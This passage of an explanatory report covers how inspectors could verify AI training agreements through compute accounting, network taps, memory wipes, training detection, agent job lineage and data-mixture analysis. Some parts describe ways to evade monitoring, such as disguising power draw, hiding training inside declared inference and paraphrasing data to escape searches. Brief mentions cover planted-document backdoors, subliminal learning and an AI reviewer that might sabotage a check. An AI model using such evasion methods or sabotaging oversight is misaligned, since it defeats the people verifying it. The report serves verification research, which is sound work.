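The checker only has to run the model on the data, which takes far less compute than training. Choi and colleagues reported that their procedures, which included a way for the developer to commit to its random seed in advance, caught all the attacks then known from proof-of-learning research.

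The test is better at exposing data that the developer declared but didn't use than data it used but left out, because an inspector can't measure the loss on data the developer hasn't handed over. Omissions matter more for judging purpose, since a developer training a model for AI research would have little reason to invent data but might want to leave out a set of research tasks. Re-running sampled segments of the training can reveal an omission, because training without the missing data should produce different weights, but only if one of those segments used that data.

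### Six kinds of evidence

By 2025 researchers were combining several kinds of evidence so that an inspector wouldn't depend on any one of them. Baker and colleagues describe six layers:

| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Chips log traces of their own work for confidential analysis | Inspectors may not trust the supplier, and insecure chips may need replacing |
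| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted copy the data passing between chips and compare them with the declared job | The strongest versions need new hardware around the chips |
| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar instruments help estimate total chip use, while trusted chips re-run a sample of jobs | Both sides need a separate cluster they can trust |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations through a protected channel | Success depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
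| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Accomplices may lie without giving themselves away |
| National intelligence | Agencies use human sources, hacking and intercepted signals | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

They call the layers largely independent and argue that a full version of any one could verify compliance by itself. If three independent layers would each miss a violation 30% of the time, all three would miss it only 2.7% of the time. But whistleblower programmes and interviews both fail if the few people who know about a violation are loyal, so combining those two probably helps less than this calculation implies.

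Engineering work in 2026 has focused on the network taps. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, working draft, MIRI) describes a design that would work with chips already in use. Taps on the cables hash everything that enters or leaves a group of chips. The inspector receives the hashes, and the developer keeps the data. Later the inspector picks some hashes at random, and the developer has to feed the matching data into a sealed facility on its own site, where each side has a computer. Both computers repeat the declared computation, and no verdict leaves the facility unless they agree. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes the hashing in more detail.

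This design does not need a chip that both sides trust. According to Cankaya, nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that rival states could both trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple circuits. The taps would also record much more than occasional snapshots of weights do. They would capture individual requests to a model, so inspectors could re-examine old records with better software.

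A mismatch wouldn't prove cheating. It might come from a false declaration, but it could also come from a bug in the checking software or a cosmic ray that flipped one bit. If one honest segment in 1,000 failed for technical reasons, 300 re-runs would have about a 26% chance of raising at least one false alarm. Cankaya points out that cheaters could pass off violations as malfunctions if inspectors were too forgiving, but that an agreement would soon collapse if inspectors treated every malfunction as a violation. The draft calls for tests to find the usual causes of false alarms and for an agreed procedure that ends by attributing each mismatch to error or malice, but it leaves the details of that procedure open.

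Inspectors have one advantage over a cheater who wants to stay hidden, because the cheater has to succeed every time. On 100,000 chips, a secret run as large as the coding assistant's would last about 87 days. If each day carried an independent 5% chance of exposure, the developer would have about a 99% chance of being caught. But the days may not be independent. Cankaya notes that a government could practise in secret on a replica of the monitoring equipment, and a method that worked on the first day might well work on the rest.

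### Accounting for every chip

Genuine records of one run can't rule out another. For that, inspectors have to balance chip-hours as nuclear inspectors balance plutonium, a method called compute accounting. In its simplest form:

unexplained chip-hours = (number of chips × hours available) − hours spent on verified jobs − hours verified as idle.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how a datacentre would use it. The operator keeps a register of every job, inspectors check a sample of the entries, and the operator then shows that the unexplained hours are too few for a violation. Power meters give a separate estimate of how heavily the chips were used.

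A small percentage of a large fleet can still be a lot of computing. A company with 1.7 million H100s has about 1.2 billion chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors could explain 98% of them, the remaining 2% would be about 24 million. The coding assistant's run took about 208 million chip-hours, so the unexplained time would add up to another run of that size in under nine months. Inspectors would have to set their tolerance in chip-hours and lower the percentage they allow as the fleet grew.

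Inspectors would also need to know how long each declared job should take. The coding assistant would have needed about 185 million chip-hours if the chips had run at 45% of their rated speed instead of 40%. An inspector who wrongly accepted the 40% figure would treat 23 million chip-hours of unknown activity as part of a legitimate run. Baker and colleagues list this as an open problem, because inspectors would have to estimate the best speed a given job could reach on a given cluster and the power it should draw.

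Some proposals try to rule out hidden training without requiring an explanation of each job. Scher and Thiergart suggest slowing the connections between groups of perhaps 128 chips, so that the groups can still answer text requests but can't efficiently train a large model together. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* proposes protocols to check for a property that inference naturally has and frontier training can't have. Both depend on distinguishing training from inference, which also affects what an inspector can learn from code and logs.

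All of this covers only the datacentres that inspectors know about. To find the others, Scher and Thiergart would track chips instead of searching for buildings. Many small sites could train a model together, so even a datacentre with 5,000 chips might matter, and a secret one could be hard to spot. Chip production is much more concentrated, with fewer than two dozen factories able to make sufficiently advanced chips in 2023, by Shavit's count. Inspectors could register each new chip at the factory and track it to its owner. Chips bought before registration began would be harder to trace, and some lack the security features that Shavit's scheme needs.

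The AI Futures Project's Plan A proposes that the United States and China move nearly all their AI chips to licensed datacentres that the other side may inspect. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the group thinks governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips, mostly because giant datacentres are hard to hide and manufacturers have customer records.

The other 1.5% might still be enough for a large run. If the world had, for illustration, the equivalent of 10 million H100s, 150,000 would remain unaccounted for. At 40% of their rated speed, they could train a model the size of the coding assistant in about 58 days. They would probably be scattered across many places and include older chips, which would make training slower and harder. Even so, an inspector couldn't claim to have ruled out every run of that size anywhere. An inspector could make that claim more confidently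 about a single company whose chips were all on the register.

Inspectors can also learn from a refusal. Shavit compares this to a financial audit, where refusing to cooperate is itself a sign of guilt. If a developer can't explain a block of chip time, or won't supply a transcript for a recorded hash, the inspector has reason to be suspicious without having to infer purpose from code. The developer might be hiding a prohibited run, or an ordinary one that it considers a trade secret.

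### How close the tools are to use

Parts of the system already exist. Aarne, who works on compute policy at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, explains in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* that some hardware can prove how it is configured and operators can run jobs in protected environments. Linking these features to cameras and access records, so that an outsider could check a whole datacentre, is still a proposal.

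The most detailed trial results concern memory wipes, which inspectors would use to erase anything an operator had stored on a machine without declaring it. The engineering firm Amodo Design tested a method in which the inspector sends a short seed and the operator's machine uses it to calculate enough numbers to fill its memory. The inspector then asks for the numbers at random locations and allows too little time to recalculate them. If the machine answers correctly in time, the numbers must have been in its memory, leaving no room for anything else.

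Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* reports that the wiping method worked on a Raspberry Pi, a very small computer, where it cleared more than 1,900 of 2,000 megabytes of working memory and all of an attached drive. Extrapolating from tests on larger hardware, the firm estimates that wiping one compute tray of Nvidia's GB200 system would take about 43 minutes without its disks and about 24 hours with them. Disks are the bottleneck. A one-terabyte drive advertised at 4,000 megabytes a second averaged only about 160 and took more than an hour and a half to fill. Amodo also had to correct its first results, which had left out part of a security requirement. The firm now wants to try writing to several disks at once, or keeping storage outside the trays.

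Larger trials were under way by mid-2026. Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot that combines network taps with the DiFR method on a rack of H200 chips, and a testbed at the startup Lucid Computing, where a government-funded team attacks monitoring equipment on racks of H100 servers. The attackers control the test plan and publish their results, including failures. This matters because defences that work against cooperative engineers may not work against a government. Both trials are still far smaller than a datacentre with 100,000 chips.

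Estimates of when the technology will be ready vary. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart wrote that the vast majority of the approaches they reviewed needed years of research. Baker and colleagues thought that determined states could probably get round both the chip features and the external devices until that research made substantial progress. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang argue that no technical building block for verifying training exists. They favour zero-knowledge proofs, cryptographic methods that let one side prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. Other analysts have judged these impractical for frontier models. Astral Codex Ten gave a more optimistic estimate in July 2026, putting the monitoring technology in Plan A one to two years away. The blog's author had recently recommended grants to organisations building it.

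Inspectors could use less technical methods, such as counting chips, putting up cameras and interviewing staff, as soon as governments let them in. Scher and Thiergart think that greater access can often make up for missing technology. But cameras can only show that chips have stayed in place, not what they are computing. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert who relied heavily on AI for research, concludes in the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* that a treaty to pause training today would probably require shutting datacentres down, with inspectors and satellites to confirm it. The datacentres could switch back on once the technical tools were available.

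## What do training code and logs show about the aim of a run?

If the records are genuine, the training code describes nearly everything about how the developer made the coding assistant. The architecture fixes the number of weights and how much text the model can process at once. The optimiser adjusts the weights to improve a quantity called the objective. The data loader selects and orders the training examples, and the graders' reward functions define what counts as success in post-training.

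An inspector can use the settings in the code to check the declared size of the run. Training a standard language model takes about 6 FLOP per weight for each token, two to make the prediction and four to work out how the weights should change. If the coding assistant has 400 billion weights and its developer pre-trained it on 100 trillion tokens, pre-training took about 6 × (4×10¹¹) × 10¹⁴ = 2.4×10²⁶ FLOP. That leaves 6×10²⁵ of the declared 3×10²⁶ FLOP for post-training. The logged chip-hours should be consistent with these figures.

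The code is much less informative about purpose, because nearly all large language models have a similar architecture and start by learning to predict text. The cost of running the model is a possible exception. If a model would always cost more to run than customers would pay, an inspector might ask why the company built it. But developers also train expensive models to teach smaller ones, which they then sell.

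The logs record the compute used, the loss at each step, the interruptions, who or what started each job, and where the resulting files went. A loss far below what known methods would reach with the same compute suggests a better algorithm or better data, but a company selling coding assistants wants both. Most restarts follow hardware failures. Meta counted 466 interruptions in 54 days when it trained its largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips. At the same rate per chip, the coding assistant's run on 100,000 chips would be interrupted roughly 4,600 times in 87 days. Software can compare the settings before and after each restart, so the inspector only has to review the restarts where somebody changed the data, the objective or the reward functions.

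### Training or inference?

The easiest thing to establish from code is whether a job trains a model at all. Training code updates the model's weights, while inference code only reads them. Inspectors who can't see the code may still be able to tell, because chips behave differently during training and inference. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its researchers' recent papers describes a classifier by Robi Rahman and Sabiha Tajdari that recognises training from signs such as a chip's memory use and power consumption.

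The chip itself reports those readings, so an owner who controls the chip could falsify them. Outside sensors avoid this problem. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) looks for the short dip in electric current that occurs when the optimiser updates the weights. The researchers recorded 17 models during inference and during training, along with 250 samples of non-AI work. A single update could be visible even between periods of inference. They set the threshold for a suspicious dip just high enough that none of their ordinary inference or non-AI recordings crossed it, so the lack of false alarms in those recordings is little evidence of how the rule would perform on new ones. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses similar recordings from an Nvidia H200 chip, some of them with episodes of training hidden inside declared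 inference.

A developer can also change how a training job draws power. In one demonstration, Claude Fable arranged a small job so that its power curve roughly traced the outline of a reclining man, while the network still learned normally. Scher and Thiergart had expected power readings to be hard to rely on against a determined state. They thought even temporary access to the code would help, because inspectors could then collect correctly labelled examples of the developer's own jobs.

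### Why no program can sort all programs

Even with full access to the code, no inspection software can correctly tell, for every possible program, whether that program will ever produce a trained network. This limit goes back to Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no general method can tell whether an arbitrary program will ever finish.

A perfect training detector would let us determine whether any program P finishes, which Turing showed to be impossible in general. We could write a new program that runs P, discards its output and then trains a small neural network. The new program produces a trained network only if P finishes, so the detector's verdict on it would reveal whether P finishes. Henry Gordon Rice extended the argument in 1953. Under Rice's theorem, no program can decide in every case whether another program has a given property in what it computes, unless all programs have that property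 or none do.

The theorem covers every possible program, including ones that nobody would write for an honest reason. Inspectors can still classify particular programs and refuse any that are too hard to classify. An agreement might permit only jobs made up of a fixed graph of mathematical operations, with a maximum length and no open-ended loops. StableHLO, a standard format for machine-learning calculations, could be the starting point. Every permitted job would then end after a known number of operations, and software could trace each one to see whether anything changes the weights. For datacentres that only do inference, the rule could be stricter and permit only listed code and weights, which inspectors would recognise by their hashes. Developers would have to rewrite some harmless programs or do without them.

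Tracing changes to the weights could still miss a new training method that stores what it learns somewhere else.

### Limiting each piece of work

*Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* avoids having to recognise training methods. It limits how much information and compute each piece of work can use, whatever the program does. The developer first freezes a copy of the model's weights and the inference code. The datacentre's traffic must then divide into pairs, each with one input and one output, that meet three conditions:

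- The input is smaller than a set size.
- The output is smaller than a set size.
- Producing the output from the input and the frozen files takes no more than a set amount of compute.

Ordinary inference meets these conditions because an answer depends only on the prompt and the frozen model. Inspectors can check a sample of prompt-answer pairs by re-running the prompts, without seeing the developer's confidential code.

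A training run on a trillion tokens, which is small by current standards, needs a million times as much input as a million-token prompt and at least a million times as much compute. If the developer cut the run into pieces the size of an ordinary request, each piece would have to start from the weights and optimiser values that the last piece produced. For a model with a trillion weights, these take up 10 to 20 terabytes. They aren't in the frozen files, so they count as input, and they are five to ten million times larger than the million-token prompt, which takes up about 2 megabytes.

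A margin that large allows for a developer compressing its files or finding a better algorithm. Just slowing the connections between racks of chips gives a smaller margin. At 10 megabytes a second, a rack would take about 28 hours to send one full update for a trillion-weight model. But Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion weights, was trained with updates shared only every 30 steps and compressed 146-fold. If the same method worked for a trillion weights, a rack would spend about 50 minutes sending for every five minutes of calculation, so training would be only about ten times slower.

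The AI Futures Project's Plan A would need a much larger slowdown. At the optimistic end of the group's estimates, 0.1% of the world's compute would remain unmonitored, so inspectors would have to slow training on the monitored chips about a thousandfold before the hidden chips became the larger concern. The tenfold figure is a rough guess because nobody has shown that the Covenant method works at frontier scale, where thousands of groups of chips would have to cooperate instead of about 20.

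Reinforcement learning also makes training harder to distinguish from inference. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* points out that a large part of it is inference, because the model has to generate attempts before anyone can score them. A chip producing practice attempts for the coding assistant does much the same work as a chip answering a customer. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the distinction may stop being a reliable basis for rules as developers gain more from extra inference and small later adjustments to a model.

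### One kind of training or another

The coding assistant's developer has already declared that it is training a model, so the inspector would learn nothing new from any of these methods. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, contrasts checking that chips do only inference with checking that training obeys agreed limits. The second check is probably harder, but it would let some training continue. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that inspectors can learn little about compliance with more detailed rules from totals, such as a model's training FLOP or the share of compute that goes to training, and need evidence about individual jobs. The network taps that Cankaya and colleagues designed would collect such evidence, but their paper does not cover how to judge whether a declared job is allowed.

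*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests having an AI system read a developer's code, experiment logs and research documents. To protect trade secrets, the system would report only findings that bear on compliance, such as a new training algorithm in a file. Inspectors would need to know that the review happened every time, and that nobody had tricked the system or given it a reason to sabotage the check. For training on large monitored clusters, Scher proposes checking whether the code uses any method that is both new and relevant to frontier AI.

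Novelty is easier to check than purpose, because reviewers can compare the code with methods known by a given date. Scher is considering an agreement that halts frontier research, so a new method would be a sign of a violation. Novelty would be a poor test where commercial development continues, since companies compete by finding better methods. Scher also expects most realistic definitions of prohibited research to be hard to enforce by classifying what chips are doing.

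### Jobs that AI agents start

Logs may be more useful than code, because they can show how a company arrived at its methods. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each research job carry a record of its owner, code and datasets, the AI agent that started it, and any jobs or agents it started. Logs of inference inside the company would list the research jobs a model launched and note whether its outputs went into training. An inspector could use these links, known as job lineage, to trace a finished model back through the experiments behind it.

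One night's entries at the coding assistant's developer might look like this:

| Time | Started by | Change since the last job | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 01:04 | Agent, on an engineer's instruction | None | 2.310 |
| 01:52 | Agent | Learning rate halved | 2.304 |
| 02:40 | Agent | Batch size doubled | 2.306 |
| 03:28 | Agent | New optimiser code, written by the agent | 2.281 |
| 04:16 | Agent | Same optimiser code, larger model | 2.195 |

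**An agent started the jobs.** This is weak evidence of automated research, because agents do other work too. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August 2026 interactive AI agents at the company worked six hours for every hour that employees worked. Sales and contract staff also use them. An inspector who treated every job started by an agent as suspicious would have to investigate much of the company's routine work.

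A person's name on a job is also weak evidence that the person supervised it. Wilmers and colleagues estimate that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. The engineer listed as the owner of the jobs above may have read the results carefully, or may have typed a one-sentence instruction and not checked them.

**Many small variants ran in sequence.** Before an expensive run, engineers choose settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each step. They usually do this by trying many values on small models, which is called hyperparameter search. Software has run these searches overnight for years, and some of it uses earlier results to choose the next value. The first three jobs in the table would be ordinary at any company that trains models.

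The job at 03:28 is harder to explain as a search. Search software tries values within a range that a person has set, whereas this agent did a small piece of AI research when it wrote a new method, saw an improvement and then tested the method on a larger model. An inspector could look for long chains of such jobs and count how many ran since a person last gave an instruction. A long chain wouldn't be enough by itself, because automated tests of existing software can run every night for months without human input. A chain of several hundred jobs in which agents kept rewriting the training method and chose each experiment from the last result would be much stronger evidence.

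Even this signature may become less informative, as AI-written code did, when more commercial developers automate their research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publish how much of their AI research is done by AI. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) gives the company's figure for September.

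**The outputs went into the next model's training.** This can be ordinary practice rather than the start of a recursion. Developers use existing models to write practice problems, grade answers and filter web pages. Dean and Larsen also allow for customers' conversations with a model that a company later trains on, either directly or after paraphrasing them. An inspector would learn more from the kind of output than from the link itself. A new optimiser is a research result, so it would show that the earlier model did some of the researchers' work. Ten million graded answers would not show this, because they are training data.

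### What the coding assistant's inspector would know

After reading all the code and logs, the inspector would know that the company trained one model of the declared size, first to predict text and then on software tasks. The lineage might also show that agents started 3,000 of the 4,000 small experiments that preceded the run, and that the company adopted two methods the agents had devised. If the rule forbids AI systems from carrying out AI research, this is evidence that the company broke it through its use of an earlier model. But a company could use the same agents in the same way to develop a translation model.

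Where the finished weights are sent is more direct evidence of what the model is for. The log might show that one copy went to the servers that handle customers' requests and another to the research cluster. But the company would need a copy on the research cluster for testing before release, whatever it planned to do afterwards. To find out whether that copy was later used to run experiments, the inspector would need the cluster's job logs from the following months, which don't exist when the training run ends.

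## Does the data mixture show which capabilities a run is meant to produce?

The coding assistant's developer pre-trained it on 100 trillion tokens and had to decide how many of them would be code. This decision looks like a better guide to the run's aim than the architecture or the loss curve, because developers change the data mixture to change what the model can do. To infer the aim from the mixture, an inspector needs to know how developers choose the mixture and how closely particular skills depend on particular data.

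### How developers choose a mixture

Some developers set the shares by hand. Others use a more systematic method, which Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026), in *Olmix*, describe from their work on Olmo 3, an open family of models from the Allen Institute for AI:

1. Engineers sort the data into domains, such as Python code or web pages about health.
2. They train a "swarm" of small models, each on a different mixture, and test all of them on the same tasks. For m domains, Olmix uses 3(m + 1) models of 30 million weights each, so 64 domains would take 195 models.
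3. They fit a formula that predicts the test results from the shares.
4. Software finds the shares with the best predicted result, within a limit on how often any domain may repeat.

In tests on models with a billion weights, this approach improved results by 11.6% over using each domain in proportion to its size.

Each domain's final share of the data mixture depends on supply as well as on the developer's aim. *Olmo 3* (2025) had a budget of 6 trillion tokens, and its developers avoided repeating any domain more than about four to seven times, so a scarce domain couldn't get a large share, however useful it was.

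The aim of the run shapes the mixture in step 2, through the choice of tasks. Chen and colleagues used 52 tasks, covering mathematics, code and common-sense questions. An inspector would probably learn more from such a list than from the resulting data shares. A company might test its models on AI research for safety reasons, but it would have much less reason to choose training data to maximise their scores.

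The shares of each kind of data can also mislead an inspector. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report on six open models from the Institute of Foundation Models in Abu Dhabi, compares three candidate mixtures. In models with 1.5 billion weights, a mixture rich in instructions and worked answers averaged 40.5 on 13 benchmarks, and one rich in web text averaged 36.6. But the team's scaling formulas predicted that the web-heavy mixture would lead at 31 billion weights, by 57.4 to 55.1. The team chose the web-heavy mixture for models that it wanted to be good at reasoning and programming, so an inspector who took the large share of web text as a sign of modest technical ambitions would have been wrong.

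Ordinary mixtures vary widely too. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) compares four in which code and mathematics together make up 0% to 15% of the data. *Distilled Continuous Diffusion Language Models Can Write Code in Few Steps* (2026) describes a model meant for programming, whose data was 50% code and 16% mathematics. If half of the coding assistant's tokens were code, that would only confirm what its developer had declared. Inspectors should also count the tokens that a model processed instead of relying on the settings file, because the two can differ. The diffusion model's developers set the share of web text at 20%, but the model got 24.6%.

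Data mixtures may reveal less about a run's intended capabilities as compute grows. The experiments in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) suggest that with enough compute and a limited supply of data, it is best not to filter the data at all. Developers who acted on this finding would train on nearly all the data they had, whatever capabilities they wanted.

### When the model sees the data

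Many developers increase the share of selected data near the end of pre-training. *Jais 2* (2026), on a family of Arabic-centred models, reports that doing this in the last 10% of training improved benchmark scores in a test model with 2.7 billion weights. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) reports that the effect of the amount of specialised data depends on when it is introduced. Its experiments began adding such data after 12 billion to 105 billion tokens of pre-training, at shares from 10% to 80%. For code, 80% worked best when it started early, but such high shares did harm when they started late.

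Not every study finds that late changes matter. In preliminary experiments for *UltraBERT* (2026), different schedules barely affected results after fine-tuning. *UltraBERT* suggests that late data change how a model performs on a test without extra training but have little effect on what it knows. The model is an encoder, which analyses text instead of writing it, so the finding may not carry over to a coding assistant.

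An inspector should still ask for the shares at each stage, because a late change may be hard to see in the total. Suppose machine-learning papers make up 1% of the coding assistant's data for most of the run and 10% in the last tenth. Their overall share would be only 1.9%. But a change partway through isn't suspicious in itself. The K2-Horizon team changed its largest model's data mixture midway through pre-training, having started the run before all the data were ready.

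### Leaving one field out

The best evidence that data control a narrow capability comes from experiments that remove the relevant data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, with and without text on weapons-relevant biology. Their strongest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list of 6,178, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main stage and 9.4% in a shorter final stage. The filtered models trained on the same number of tokens to keep the comparison fair.

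| Test | Unfiltered model | Filtered model | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons-related biology, multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% | 25% |
| Weapons-related biology, each answer judged separately | 36.3% | 24.4% | 25% |
| General knowledge (the MMLU benchmark) | 44.9% | 43.2% | 25% |

The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of relevant biology papers. The filtered models were more than ten times as resistant to this training as models given safeguards only after pre-training.

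But 305 million tokens is only about 0.06% of what the models had already been trained on. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't very much, and think an attacker's main difficulty would be finding good data. An AI company that had filtered its own data would still have the data it removed.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical text from the training data of models with up to 1.8 billion weights. They filtered individual tokens, so a document could stay in the data without its medical passages. The largest filtered model predicted medical articles about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. When they removed whole documents instead, the filtered model matched an unfiltered one trained with about 1/30 of the compute. The token-filtered model scored near chance on medical exam questions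 and slightly below an unfiltered model on biology, with no loss in other subjects. The effect grew with model size, which is encouraging for its use on frontier models.

Developers can also suppress a capability more actively. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) interrupted the pre-training of a billion-weight model with steps that made it worse at predicting medical text. The model then needed over 20 times as much medical training to catch up with an unfiltered model as one that had only undergone filtering.

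### Would it work for AI research?

AI research draws on code, mathematics and knowledge of machine learning. The coding assistant needs the first two, so its developer could remove only the third. The closest test is in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which examines whether text about AI affects how models behave. A keyword filter flagged 9.3% of the pre-training data as discussing AI, and models trained without those documents did about as well as the others on general benchmarks. This suggests a company could probably remove most text about AI without ruining its product. But these benchmarks didn't measure skill at AI research, and much of the flagged text would have been ordinary discussion of AI.

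The biology result may not carry over to AI research. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts that come from a small part of the data. How a particular virus spreads is such a fact. Working out why a program fails, or which of two experiments to run first, is a more general skill that a model could learn from any large software project. Their filtered models also answered well when given a passage containing the answer. Similarly, a coding assistant with a search tool could read machine-learning papers as it worked, even if they had been filtered out of its training data.

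*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open question whether data filtering can limit a dangerous capability that is closely intertwined with a useful one, as attack is with defence in cybersecurity. AI research and programming are probably at least as hard to separate.

Finding machine-learning text in the coding assistant's training data would reveal very little about the run's purpose, because openly released general models are also trained on plenty of it. The K2-Horizon team generated 335 billion tokens on data science, including the design of machine-learning systems, equal to about 1.5% of the 22-trillion-token corpus behind four of its models. Deliberate removal of such text would be more informative, because a developer aiming at automated AI research would have little reason to do it. The developer would also be giving up some sales,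 since many customers build machine-learning systems.

### Skills that the text doesn't show

Models sometimes learn things that seem barely present in their training data. Rathi and Radford recall that OpenAI's GPT-2, trained on English documents in 2019, picked up basic French from phrases quoted in them. They also note that some text improves a capability without containing any of the relevant knowledge. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats predicting which data a model needs to learn a given behaviour as a research frontier. An inspector therefore can't calculate a model's abilities from the share of each kind of data in the mixture.

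Text written by other models adds a further difficulty because it can pass on traits it never mentions. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. They told a "teacher" model to love cats and had it continue lists of random numbers. They then removed anything that wasn't a number and fine-tuned a "student" model on the lists. The student also began naming cats as its favourite animal, though an inspector reading its training data would have seen only numbers.

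The effect seems fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on open models using LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. In one test with wolves instead of cats, the student mentioned wolves in about 50% of its answers, up from 9% before fine-tuning, but in only 13% when the researchers left out the standard opening instruction it had seen during fine-tuning. When they trained all the weights instead of using LoRA, the effect disappeared. Pre-training also adjusts all the weights, and a liking for wolves is much simpler than an ability to do research. Subliminal learning is thus a better reason to worry about hidden loyalties than about hidden research skills.

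Ordinary imitation matters more here, because a model can learn a skill from a teacher model's worked solutions, which may even be better than the teacher's usual work. When the K2-Horizon team's teacher failed at programming tasks, a second model that knew the answers gave it hints, which raised the share of tasks with a successful solution from 54% to 73%. An inspector who used the teacher's test scores to judge the training data would have underrated it.

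But synthetic data can also be the easiest kind to interpret. Developers take web text more or less as they find it, but they have to request synthetic text, usually with written prompts. The K2-Horizon team used templates for 58 genres and 47 ways of reasoning, among other things. If the coding assistant's developer had asked for ten million accounts of an AI choosing its next training experiment, the prompt would be better evidence of purpose than any of the accounts. Inspectors should ask for the prompts and the name of the model that generated the text.

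### Searching 100 trillion tokens

At 250 words a minute without a break, a person would need about 570,000 years to read the coding assistant's pre-training data, so inspectors would have to take samples or use software.

As with re-running, a random sample will probably include common kinds of document but miss rare ones. If internal research logs were one document in 10,000, a random sample of 30,000 documents would have a 95% chance of including at least one. But some data matter even in tiny amounts. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, cite a finding that 250 planted documents were enough to give models with up to 13 billion weights a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular phrase. If the coding assistant's data consisted of 100 billion documents, a sample of a million would have only a 0.25% chance of including one of the 250. Skill at AI research presumably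 takes far more data than a backdoor, so a sample should be more likely to include some of that data.

Software can check every document, but it makes mistakes. In one test, O'Brien and colleagues' keyword list caught 98% of the documents they were looking for, but more than half of those it flagged were false alarms. Real training data would contain a smaller proportion of relevant documents, so the share of false alarms would be higher. The researchers therefore had a small language model review the flagged documents. In the version that used the most compute, filtering took 0.83% as much compute as training. The same percentage of the coding assistant's 3×10²⁶ FLOP would occupy 1,000 H100s for about 72 days, though O'Brien and colleagues think the percentage could fall for larger models.

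A developer could also disguise the text. The K2-Horizon team searched its data for benchmark questions by looking for matching sequences of words, and acknowledges that this misses paraphrased or translated questions. Research logs rewritten as textbook chapters could escape a similar search.

### If the developer withholds the data

An inspector who has the weights but not the data can still learn something about the data from how well the model predicts different kinds of text. Rathi and Radford's filtered models had an unusually high loss on medical articles compared with other subjects. An inspector could also measure the coding assistant's loss on recent machine-learning papers and compare it with that of models whose data are public. A surprisingly low loss would suggest that the training data contained a large amount of similar text, but it wouldn't give the exact share or show why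 the developer included it.

The tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, offers another clue. Most tokenizers are built with byte-pair encoding, which starts with single bytes and repeatedly joins the pair that occurs most often in a sample of text. The order of these joins therefore reflects what was common in the sample. In 2024, Hayase and colleagues used this order to estimate that code made up about 60% of the sample used to build GPT-3.5's tokenizer.

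A tokenizer gives evidence about the sample it was trained on, which may differ greatly from the model's training data. About 24% of the K2-Horizon tokenizer's sample was Arabic, because the team wanted it to handle Arabic well, but all multilingual text together made up only about 7% of the pre-training mixture. A developer can also reuse an old tokenizer for a new model.

A model's odd habits can reveal more specific details of its training. In one set of K2-Horizon training examples, the code was always in a folder called "/workspace". The model kept looking for that folder when the code was elsewhere, and in those cases its pass rate fell by 40%. If the coding assistant kept looking for folders that existed only on its developer's research cluster, an inspector could reasonably suspect that the developer had trained it on work done there.

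### Which mixtures would be informative?

A source's share of the tokens is a poor measure of how much the developer valued it, because some sources are tiny. A better measure is

emphasis = share of the training tokens ÷ share of the data available.

UltraBERT's developers went through their main web collection 1.17 times and their mathematics collection 2.8 times, giving mathematics about 2.4 times the emphasis. Differences of that size are ordinary. Suppose the coding assistant's developer has 10 billion tokens of internal research logs and uses them seven times near the end of pre-training. The logs would make up only 0.07% of the run, but using them this way would be hard to explain as routine use of available text.

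Internal code is more ambiguous. *SERA* (2026) finds that when developers adapt a coding model to one codebase, the proportion of data from that codebase matters most. A company would therefore have reason to include a lot of its own training software whether it wanted the model to improve that software or only to help its engineers fix bugs. Research logs are less ambiguous because they contain failed experiments, loss curves and arguments about what to try next, which would not help a customer repair a billing system.

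| What the inspector finds | Ordinary explanation | Value as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the tokens are code | The product writes code | Almost none |
| Public machine-learning papers and textbooks | General models usually train on them, and some customers need them | Very little |
| A lot of the company's own code | Its engineers want help with their work | Some |
| Internal research logs, repeated often and placed late | Hard to find for a product sold to outsiders | Strong evidence of an aim to assist or automate AI research |
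| Prompts asking for examples of AI running its own research | Safety tests might need a few, but not millions | Strong, if the quantity is large |
| Machine-learning text deliberately removed | The company accepts a weaker product | Some evidence of an ordinary purpose |

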